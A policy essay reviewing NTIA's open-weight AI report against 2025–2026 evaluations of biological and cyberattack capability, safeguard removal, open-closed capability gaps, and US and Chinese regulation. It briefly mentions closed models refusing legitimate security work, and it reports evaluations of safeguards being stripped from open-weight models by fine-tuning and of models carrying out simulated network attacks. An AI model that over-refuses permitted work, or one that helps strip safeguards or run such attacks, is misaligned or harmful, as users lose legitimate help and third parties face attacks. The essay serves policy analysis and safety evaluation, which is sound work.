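By mid-2026 open-weight models had improved considerably. The Chinese company Z.ai released one of them, GLM-5.2, that June. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5.

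GPT-5.2 came out five months after OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High. An open-weight model may therefore have reached the level at which OpenAI thinks special biological safeguards are needed. CAISI's overall rating doesn't establish this, because it combines science, mathematics, software and cyber tests, none of which measures how much a model can help with weapons.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not involve novices or check whether the answers were accurate, so it shows how readily GLM-5.2 answers but not whether its answers would help anyone. CAISI tested the model as released, and someone with the weights could make it answer more readily.

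Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. That would offer some protection by excluding many lone amateurs, the people NTIA was most worried about in its discussion of weapons. But the protection weakens if someone else offers an altered model as a service, or if smaller models become as capable.

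NTIA's finding that models offer no help beyond what is on the internet is no longer safe to rely on. But the published tests still don't show how much more a novice could achieve with an open-weight model than with a closed one.

### Cyberattack: what models can now do

NTIA called the marginal risk "unclear", partly because attackers could already get powerful hacking tools for free and might not want to spend time and money adapting a model to their methods. It thought the most significant near-term danger might be better scam messages.

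In August 2025, there was still good reason to doubt that open-weight models could do much more. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss for hacking, but its scores barely improved. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They failed mostly because they managed their time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon, not because they lacked hacking knowledge.

Those general weaknesses have since diminished. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was four months on a set of 70 short tasks and seven months on simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to plan and act through many steps. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

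The strongest evidence so far concerns Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests run shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

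UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. They tested it in a simulation, which was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

Closed models remained much better at developing exploits, which are ways of turning a software flaw into an attack. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best closed models ran code of their choice on the target for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. A capable attacker could therefore still find it worthwhile to get around a closed model's safeguards.

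Open-weight models have fewer obstacles to misuse. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but did not refuse any of ten exploit-development tasks, which did not state a harmful purpose. CAISI had to test the American models' capabilities with some safeguards turned off, whereas ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on.

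Cost is less of an obstacle than NTIA expected. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it used for comparison. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker can afford many attempts. An attacker also has less adapting to do when the model can plan and carry out much of the work itself.

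### Cyberattack: what defenders gain

The same skills help defenders, who can use a model to find and repair a flaw before attackers exploit it. Tse and colleagues point out that a security team can run an open-weight model on its own systems and investigate an attack without depending on an outside company, which matters most when the evidence contains secrets. A closed model may also refuse to help with legitimate security work because it looks like an attack.

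For now, the most capable models available to defenders are closed. In April 2026, UK AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen in two of them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Defenders with access to such models can look for weaknesses before open-weight models catch up, but this helps only if they fix what they find.

In giving automated flaw-finding a low rating, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and closed models' lead partly supports this. They also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. That is much less certain, because these evaluations measured how well models attack, not how much they improve defense.

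Open-weight models have clearly become more useful for hacking since NTIA's report. It's harder to say how much damage they add, because without them an attacker might have used a closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

### Sexual abuse images: a clear harm from small models

NTIA was much more definite about sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, a problem Thorn had described in its comment. NTIA found that open models increased the risk compared with both closed models and older technology. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it thought open models made realistic fakes much easier to produce than photo-editing software did. It added that synthetic abuse images of children had previously been mostly unrealistic, in styles such as anime.

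The number of images matters as well as their realism. NTIA warned that offenders could produce enough to overwhelm police and the staff who remove illegal material from websites. Developers of closed models sometimes fail to block such images too. NTIA noted that someone had used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

Open weights also make it harder to identify the images. A closed service can add a hidden watermark to everything it produces. Tse and colleagues explain that people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out the watermark, or remove a labeling system that the developer built into the weights.

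The models responsible for the harms to society that NTIA discussed were too small for its inquiry. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was far below the threshold of 10 billion parameters, and NTIA acknowledged that no open-weight text-to-image model had passed it. NTIA assumed that the lessons from these smaller models would apply to larger ones.

This conflicts with NTIA's own test for marginal risk, which counted a risk only if it was greater for large models than for models outside the definition. When a small model can already produce the images, a larger one meets that condition only if it makes the problem worse, and NTIA didn't show that it would.

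### Safeguards that survive release

The case for publishing weights would be much stronger if developers could build in safeguards that users can't easily remove. Training a model to refuse doesn't achieve this, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested whether a developer could prevent the model from learning it.

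The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, they used a second AI model during the last stage of training to identify flagged documents that were harmless and keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

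The filtered models did no better than chance on a fill-in test of knowledge related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid a competing safeguard the researchers had added after training.

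This is the most encouraging result on open-weight safeguards, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a document. Combining filtering with the competing safeguard helped, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and outside documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an unsolved problem, since people increasingly connect models to search tools.

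O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds less risk when the information is easy to find, because a person can also find it without the model, unless the model is much better than a novice at understanding and combining what it finds. *Open Technical Problems* adds that researchers had not directly tested whether a large model without specialist knowledge can search as effectively as one with it.

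The tests were also easier than real misuse because they consisted mostly of factual questions. The models were far smaller and weaker than the best open-weight models of 2026, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. A determined group could also train a filtered model for longer than the researchers did. The fine-tuning of Evo on viral data shows that users can sometimes restore what a developer left out.

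OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering isn't enough. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets but found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues removed the relevant documents much more thoroughly.

Filtering training data is probably less suitable for preventing cyberattacks. Much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it, so a developer can't remove it without making the model worse at programming. Developers have to remove illegal abuse images from training data in any case, and NTIA noted that Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data had contained some. But removing them would not fully prevent models from generating such images, because people also fine-tune image models on abusive material.

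### What measurement would settle the dispute

For weapons, the most useful measurement would be a larger and more realistic version of the RAND experiment. Researchers would randomly assign novices to three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the best closed model with its normal safeguards, and one with the internet and the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Each group would attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as making a weapon. The difference in performance between the last two groups would show how much open weights add for novices. A separate trial could test trained biologists.

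Such a trial would have to be much larger than RAND's. If teams varied as much as they did in RAND's, researchers would need roughly 50 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point improvement on the nine-point scale. They could run the trial in a secure facility before a developer published the weights, so that a bad result could still affect the decision to publish.

For cyberattacks, evaluators could add active defenders to the simulated networks and give those defenders AI models too. Investigators of real attacks could record whether the attackers used an open-weight model, a closed one or neither. Researchers could also compare how quickly attackers exploit newly announced flaws with how quickly organizations repair them. If attackers became much faster after an open-weight release and defenders did not, that would be strong evidence of added risk, especially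 if investigators traced the attacks to that model.

Police and online platforms could record which model produced an abuse image whenever they can identify the model. Comparing the number of images from each model before and after major releases would help show whether new, larger models add to the harm or offenders mostly keep using the small ones they already have.

Supporters and opponents of restrictions would need to agree on a threshold before seeing any of these results. Otherwise, if a trial found that an open-weight model raised novices' success rate from 2% to 4%, one side could call that a small increase and the other a doubling.

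## Whether monitoring can give warning in time

NTIA advised the government to gather more evidence before restricting any weights. Waiting is safe only if the government gets that evidence before a developer publishes a dangerous model, since nobody can take the weights back. NTIA expected the warning to come from closed models, which usually gain new abilities first. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time before open-weight models gain the same abilities.

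### Why the recommendation depends on the runway

Suppose testers find that a new closed model can guide an amateur through making a weapon. If open-weight models take two years to catch up, the government can repeat the tests, consult the public and perhaps pass a law. With only four months, it may not finish the consultation. NTIA's inquiry, which produced only advice, took nine months from the executive order to the report.

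NTIA wanted the government to keep measuring how long open models take to match leading closed ones, but it didn't settle on an estimate. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of its report, it expected this to happen "within months or years". Monitoring could work well if the lag is years but fail if it is months.

Some models, such as the biological design tool Evo, leave no time to prepare between a closed release and an open one, because their developers publish the weights without first offering a closed version. Tests of closed chatbots would give little warning about these models, so the government would have to watch for other signs, such as the data that developers use for training.

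### The estimates in the comments

NTIA asked commenters how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. CAIP compared the benchmark scores of the best open and closed models and put the gap at about 1.5 years. Unlearn.AI, which uses AI in clinical trials, looked at how people rated the models' performance. It estimated that open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's closed ones, and expected longer gaps in fields that need specialized knowledge or data.

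Stability AI thought the lag between closed models and comparable open ones was shrinking. It counted about 28 months from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI that approached GPT-2's performance. It counted only about eight months from GPT-3.5 to Llama 2 70B, which rivaled GPT-3.5, and about ten to Falcon 180B, which outperformed it.

This comparison probably exaggerates the fall. GPT-2 is a poor example of a closed model, because OpenAI published all four sizes within nine months. The GPT-3.5 figures depend on the starting date. Stability AI evidently counted from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates an earlier GPT-3.5 model to March 2022. Counting from then would double Llama 2's delay to 16 months.

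Other commenters doubted that anyone could give a reliable figure. Meta said there were too many variables, including developers' business models. Hugging Face said estimates would change with a model's usefulness and cost. EleutherAI pointed to funding, which "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". Georgetown's CSET suggested asking developers about their models' performance and release plans, but noted that the developers might not be willing or obliged to answer.

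The doubters were mostly making a point about prediction, while the three estimates described the past, so both could be right. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in 2026 showed that EleutherAI's worry was reasonable. But Chinese companies kept publishing strong models, so the supply did not depend on Meta alone.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later measurements are more systematic. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better.

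That figure depends on a lenient test of "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it outscored the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap grew to six months.

For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That placed it between GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. The uncertainty range for its score was 148 to 159, so the lenient test could treat Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro or an even newer model.

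An earlier Epoch AI study found that the gap averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes March 2024, when people were writing their comments. By that measure, every commenter who gave a figure overestimated the gap, CAIP by the most, although their estimates would look better under a stricter test.

Epoch AI thinks its figures may be too low, for two reasons. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, supports the second reason with 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, on which open models were about twice as far behind on the private ones as on the public ones.

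CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The tasks differ, so secrecy may not explain all of the wider gap. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

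The choice of measure can change the estimated lag even for a single model. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was three months older than GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, adds an October 2026 measurement of hacking ability.

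| Source | What it measured | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
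| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Most of these gaps are shorter than the time NTIA's inquiry took. There is no clear sign that the gap is steadily closing, though Stability AI and Databricks had suggested it might be. The LessWrong post found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose slightly in 2026. For hacking, however, UK AISI found a narrower gap than in 2025.

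An average is also a poor basis for planning, because the government would be too late whenever a dangerous ability spread faster than usual. Planning for the shortest plausible gap in each field would be safer.

There is a second delay, between the release of the best models and the point when equally capable ones can run on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that this takes a year or less. Until then, people may need to rent computers to run such a model, and the company that owns the computers might be able to stop them, which it can't do once they can run the model at home.

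### Indicators, thresholds and responses

NTIA wanted the government to keep a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose

- one or more leading indicators, which warn of a danger before open-weight models pose it;
- a threshold for each indicator; and
- a set of possible responses.

An indicator could be technical, such as how well an AI agent can act on the world outside its own software. It could also be social, such as how many people use a system or how easily people can buy a material that becomes dangerous when combined with AI. NTIA also wanted indicators of benefits where officials would need to weigh those benefits against the risks.

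When an indicator reached its threshold, the government would consider a response rather than impose one automatically. Officials would still have to judge whether the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. This protects developers from restrictions triggered by a single bad test result, but it also uses up some of the warning time, especially if officials haven't agreed beforehand on how to weigh risks against benefits.

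### The example in the appendix

The report's appendix applies this method to the risk that AI will let more people, or smaller teams, make a weapon. Evaluators would test leading open and closed models to find out how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials.

NTIA put the answers into a grid with four possible responses:

- **0:** do nothing;
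- **1:** restrict open weights, and access to closed models, for specific classes of model;
- **2:** restrict specific materials;
- **3:** add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Where someone can get the materials | Average person | Specialized bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialized master's degree | Specialized doctoral degree |
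|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

NTIA gives the example of a person with a specialized master's degree who can make a weapon with a language model's help, using legally unrestricted materials from a specialty supplier. This case falls in the third column and second row of the table, where the entry is "1 or 2", meaning that the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

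The second response would have to be strict to change the answer. If the government only required suppliers to track purchases, the case would move down one row to light regulation, where the answer is still "1 or 2". If it licensed both buyers and sellers, the case would move to the bottom row, where the answer is 0. Strict control of the materials could therefore make restricting the models unnecessary.

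This might not last, because a better model could let a hobbyist make the same weapon. The case would then move one column to the left. With the materials already heavily regulated, the only response left in the grid would be to restrict the models. Controls on materials would have given the government time to prepare for that decision.

However, the grid doesn't show how long open models will take to match closed ones. If only a closed model can help the person with the master's degree, restricting weights could still keep the ability out of open models. If an open-weight model can already do it, a restriction comes too late for that model, and controlling the materials is much more promising. Because both cases fall in the same square, an agency using the grid would need to fill it in twice, once for the best closed model and once for the best open one.

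NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to experts in each field. But the grid is more concrete than most of the report, because it sets an answer before anyone knows the test results. It doesn't specify how reliably the person must succeed, how many people have that training or how much harm the weapon could do, and experts would have to settle those points before using it.

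### Why parameter counts mislead

The government can't test every model this thoroughly, so it needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine. Executive Order 14110 used size, setting a minimum of tens of billions of parameters. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, meets that minimum. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released nine months later, falls below it with 8 billion but did better on several benchmarks.

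Developers can make a model more capable without adding parameters, by training it on more or better data or by improving the training method. Epoch AI found that training data per parameter in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. A limit on parameter count therefore covers fewer and fewer of the models that can do a given task.

Training compute is a better guide, but it has the same weakness. Google's Gemma 2 9B scores 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 113.1 for Llama 2 70B, although it took about half as much compute to train. The best open-weight models of 2026 also fall far below the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold. A government that relied on that threshold would have ignored V4-Pro, one of the models that UK AISI found cheap enough for repeated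 simulated attacks on networks.

NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed using numbers like these only as a first step, then considering ten factors together. Besides size and compute, the factors include how hard it would be to reproduce the training data, how many people use the model, how it performs on particular tasks, and whether it handles special types of information such as genetic data. This list would have flagged Evo, but NTIA gave the factors no fixed weights, so a developer couldn't use it to predict whether officials would want to examine its model.

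### What the government built after January 2025

NTIA's plan lost much of its official support when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than six months after NTIA published its report. The revocation removed the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its reporting requirement for large training runs. It also ended the order's program for hiring AI experts into government, which NTIA had wanted to continue.

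In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, into CAISI. CAISI kept testing models for security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but put more emphasis on American competitiveness and on risks from foreign AI.

The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan supported open models more strongly than NTIA had. It called for leading American open models "founded on American values" and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It also asked NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models for danger, to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The plan kept some monitoring by directing CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

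CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, starting with DeepSeek's in September 2025. These evaluations are the closest thing to the first step of NTIA's plan. CAISI combines scores from many tests and charts the best American and Chinese models over time, so readers can see roughly how much warning time there is. It also tests safeguards, which an ordinary capability index leaves out.

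The evaluations are less useful as an early warning. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 only shortly before its weights came out. The GLM-5.2 assessment sets no threshold at which the government would act. Companies and agencies can learn from it what attackers can now use, which may help them prepare, but it isn't the decision system that NTIA described.

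### The classified threshold of 2026

The government eventually set a threshold in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

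Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This gives officials up to a month more warning, because they see the new abilities before the model spreads. The order also says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to testing and cooperation, whereas in NTIA's plan it could also lead to a restriction.

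The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and exempted American open-weight models. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Industry executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, so it may not be entirely voluntary in practice. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

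Nobody outside the process can check the framework's details. In August, the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the range of models it covers remained unclear.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers can't train their models to pass a test they haven't seen, and attackers don't learn which methods worry the government. But the threshold could still be public. If it is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether an open-weight model has already crossed it.

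The exemption is partly compatible with NTIA's reasoning. If American open models are always well behind closed ones, testing the closed ones should reveal most dangers first. But NTIA also wanted some open-weight models tested before release, and the exemption removes the most obvious occasion for such tests. It also means nobody in the process has to check what a user could do by fine-tuning the weights, which tests of a closed model may miss. Testing under the framework covers only hacking, so it would not detect the weapons risk in NTIA's appendix.

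The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether the government can act before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI measured in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came in April. If open-weight models were six to seven months behind, they would match those two models in October or November. The White House issued its order in June and finished the framework in August, before that date. It acted fast enough to set up voluntary testing, but it used the time to oversee closed models. Restricting weights would probably have taken longer, particularly if officials had needed new legal powers. Even existing export controls work only at certain points, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026).

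A warning can also be useful without any restriction on weights. NTIA had suggested making vulnerable systems more resilient, and the 2026 order directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order was also meant to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better access to defensive tools. These measures help against attackers using either open or closed models, including American and Chinese ones.

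UK AISI warned that the shorter gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes published in the Firefox browser's code to build working attacks on the older version before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In such cases, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, however long policymakers have to prepare.

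## Whether restrictions would work and be lawful

A timely warning about a dangerous model helps only if the government can keep the model from spreading. NTIA kept open the option of restricting future weights, but it did not determine how much one country's restriction would achieve or whether American law would allow it.

### American weights in Chinese laboratories

The security think tanks worried about rival states as well as criminals. Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well as Llama. He also thought open weights undermined American export controls on advanced chips, because a Chinese company can download a trained model without needing the chips to train it.

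Withers did not think open weights favored the United States. Everyone can use them, but a country with weaker models of its own gains more. A hostile state could also use any secret data it had, such as a collection of unpublished software exploits, to fine-tune an American model for cyberattacks.

NTIA accepted much of this. It wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Foreign companies could build on them and spend the savings on their products. Foreign armed forces could run them on their own machines, even where network connections were poor, without the American developer knowing. Possible uses included target recognition and drone swarms. But NTIA said nobody knew how much open models added to military research overall.

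The Llama example is weaker evidence about weights than it first appears, because the laboratories Withers described copied a design and a method, then trained their own weights. Meta had described both in research papers, so withholding the weights alone would not have stopped the laboratories. Withers wrote that insights about architecture and training can matter for longer than any one set of weights, though he also noted that publishing weights necessarily reveals the architecture. To prevent this copying, the government would have had to restrict the papers too, which would have been a much greater intrusion on research.

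As a compromise, Withers suggested that while the American lead lasted, the government could encourage developers to share models about as good as China's, or slightly better, and discourage them from sharing the most advanced ones. Chinese companies might then rely on American models and do less of their own research. NTIA did not discuss the proposal, though it was unusually specific about which models developers should share.

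### If other countries can build the same model

RAND told NTIA that coordination with foreign partners would be "critical". It said anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign developers could create equally capable ones. NTIA likewise counted foreign releases as an argument against restrictions.

This limits how long a restriction can help, but does not make it useless. In July 2026 the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, by UK AISI's measure. Suppose the United States had forbidden its developers to publish anything as capable as those closed models. If the gap had stayed the same, a Chinese release would have made the same abilities available to everyone within four to seven months.

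That could be enough time to repair some vulnerable systems, but probably not to replace old equipment in every hospital. A restriction might stay effective longer for a specialized model whose training data foreign developers can't get.

### What happened after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed that a Chinese company could train a strong open-weight model itself. DeepSeek also published six smaller models alongside R1. It made these by training American models (Meta's Llama) and Chinese ones (Alibaba's Qwen) on text that R1 had generated. Restricting Llama might have denied DeepSeek some of the smaller models, but not R1.

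Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models, although many observers expected their government to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic, he adds, now face cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Because the best open-weight models now come from China, an American restriction would withhold much less from Chinese developers than it would have in March 2024.

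Withers's compromise would also permit more now than it did then. It would let American developers publish models about as good as China's, so the limit rises whenever a Chinese developer releases a better one. OpenAI's gpt-oss would have fitted this rule reasonably well, since OpenAI had compared it with Chinese open-weight models before release. The compromise would still discourage American companies from publishing their best models, which most were keeping closed anyway.

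Keeping weights private does not fully protect a model from imitation either, because rivals can distill it by training their own model on its outputs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October 2026 report from Anthropic that people had tried to distill its closed Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic responded with new technical defenses. The developer of a closed model can at least try to detect and block distillation, which is not possible for the developer of an open-weight model.

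American officials have become more concerned about losing foreign users to China. NTIA had predicted that developing countries would rely less on models from rival states if they could use American open models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was "extremely interested" in ways to build American open-source models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The article suggests this was probably the main reason the White House exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review in August 2026.

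### Could the government enforce a ban?

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews would have no force unless the government also banned the models that failed them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

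Peng's objection is convincing for foreign models and for models that are already public. It is much weaker for an unreleased American model, because if the law stops the company from publishing the weights and nobody steals them, outsiders have no copy to share.

For published models, NTIA suggested requiring hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites or offer them only in select cases. This would make the weights harder for casual users to find, including some of the people who make fake sexual images. A determined attacker could still use BitTorrent or a foreign site. NTIA also recognized that a country that bans open weights would have to stop its citizens from downloading them from abroad, perhaps by blocking websites, and that this could fragment the internet.

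Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its Entity List over distillation. American companies need a license to export to organizations on that list. A listing could make it harder for a Chinese company to buy American technology for its next model, but it would not affect weights already online. Zhou describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases of Chinese models, which protect government systems but do not affect what criminals download.

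### Whether China will keep publishing

The argument that American restrictions are futile assumes that Chinese developers will keep releasing their best weights. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which some took as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi also called for "security and controllability", and that Chinese policy has long insisted on both openness and security.

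China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies and would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The simplified licensing may not reassure people who rely on Chinese models, because an official who can grant a license can usually also delay or refuse one.

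If China used that power on its most dangerous models, an American restriction would become much more effective. The two governments would need to agree roughly on which models to hold back, but their laws could differ. Hall wrote *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* before a planned discussion of AI safety between Trump and Xi. An agreement between the two countries would not bind developers elsewhere, but few of those developers could match the best American and Chinese models.

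### The claim that publishing weights is speech

An effective restriction might still violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they publish. A restriction on open weights would almost have to be a prior restraint, because punishing a developer after release does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

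In endnote 235 of its report, NTIA cited four comments on this point:

- CDT spent eight pages on free speech.
- Chilson and Whitehair based their claim of a protected interest in publishing weights on a comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly.
- Mozilla wrote that courts had repeatedly treated source code as expressive, and that "a similar argument could be made" about weights.
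- G.S. Hans, a law professor, wrote that AI companies might rely on the case of Bernstein v. Department of Justice to challenge export controls on weights.

Hans predicted an argument without endorsing it, and Mozilla was almost as cautious. Chilson and Whitehair made the firmest claim in the passages NTIA quoted. Other commenters, including the signatories of the 25 March joint letter, also raised the First Amendment. The R Street Institute questioned whether the government may regulate speech about making weapons, but set that issue aside.

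### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. The government classified encryption software as a munition and told him he needed an export license. He sued in 1995.

A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange exact ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on scientific expression, and that they were unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and did not guarantee a prompt decision or proper court review.

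The ruling has serious limits as a precedent for model weights. The majority protected source code that people read, and said that much software is probably not expressive. It did not decide whether object code is expressive, so Chilson and Whitehair's comparison of weights to object code leaves the status of weights undecided too.

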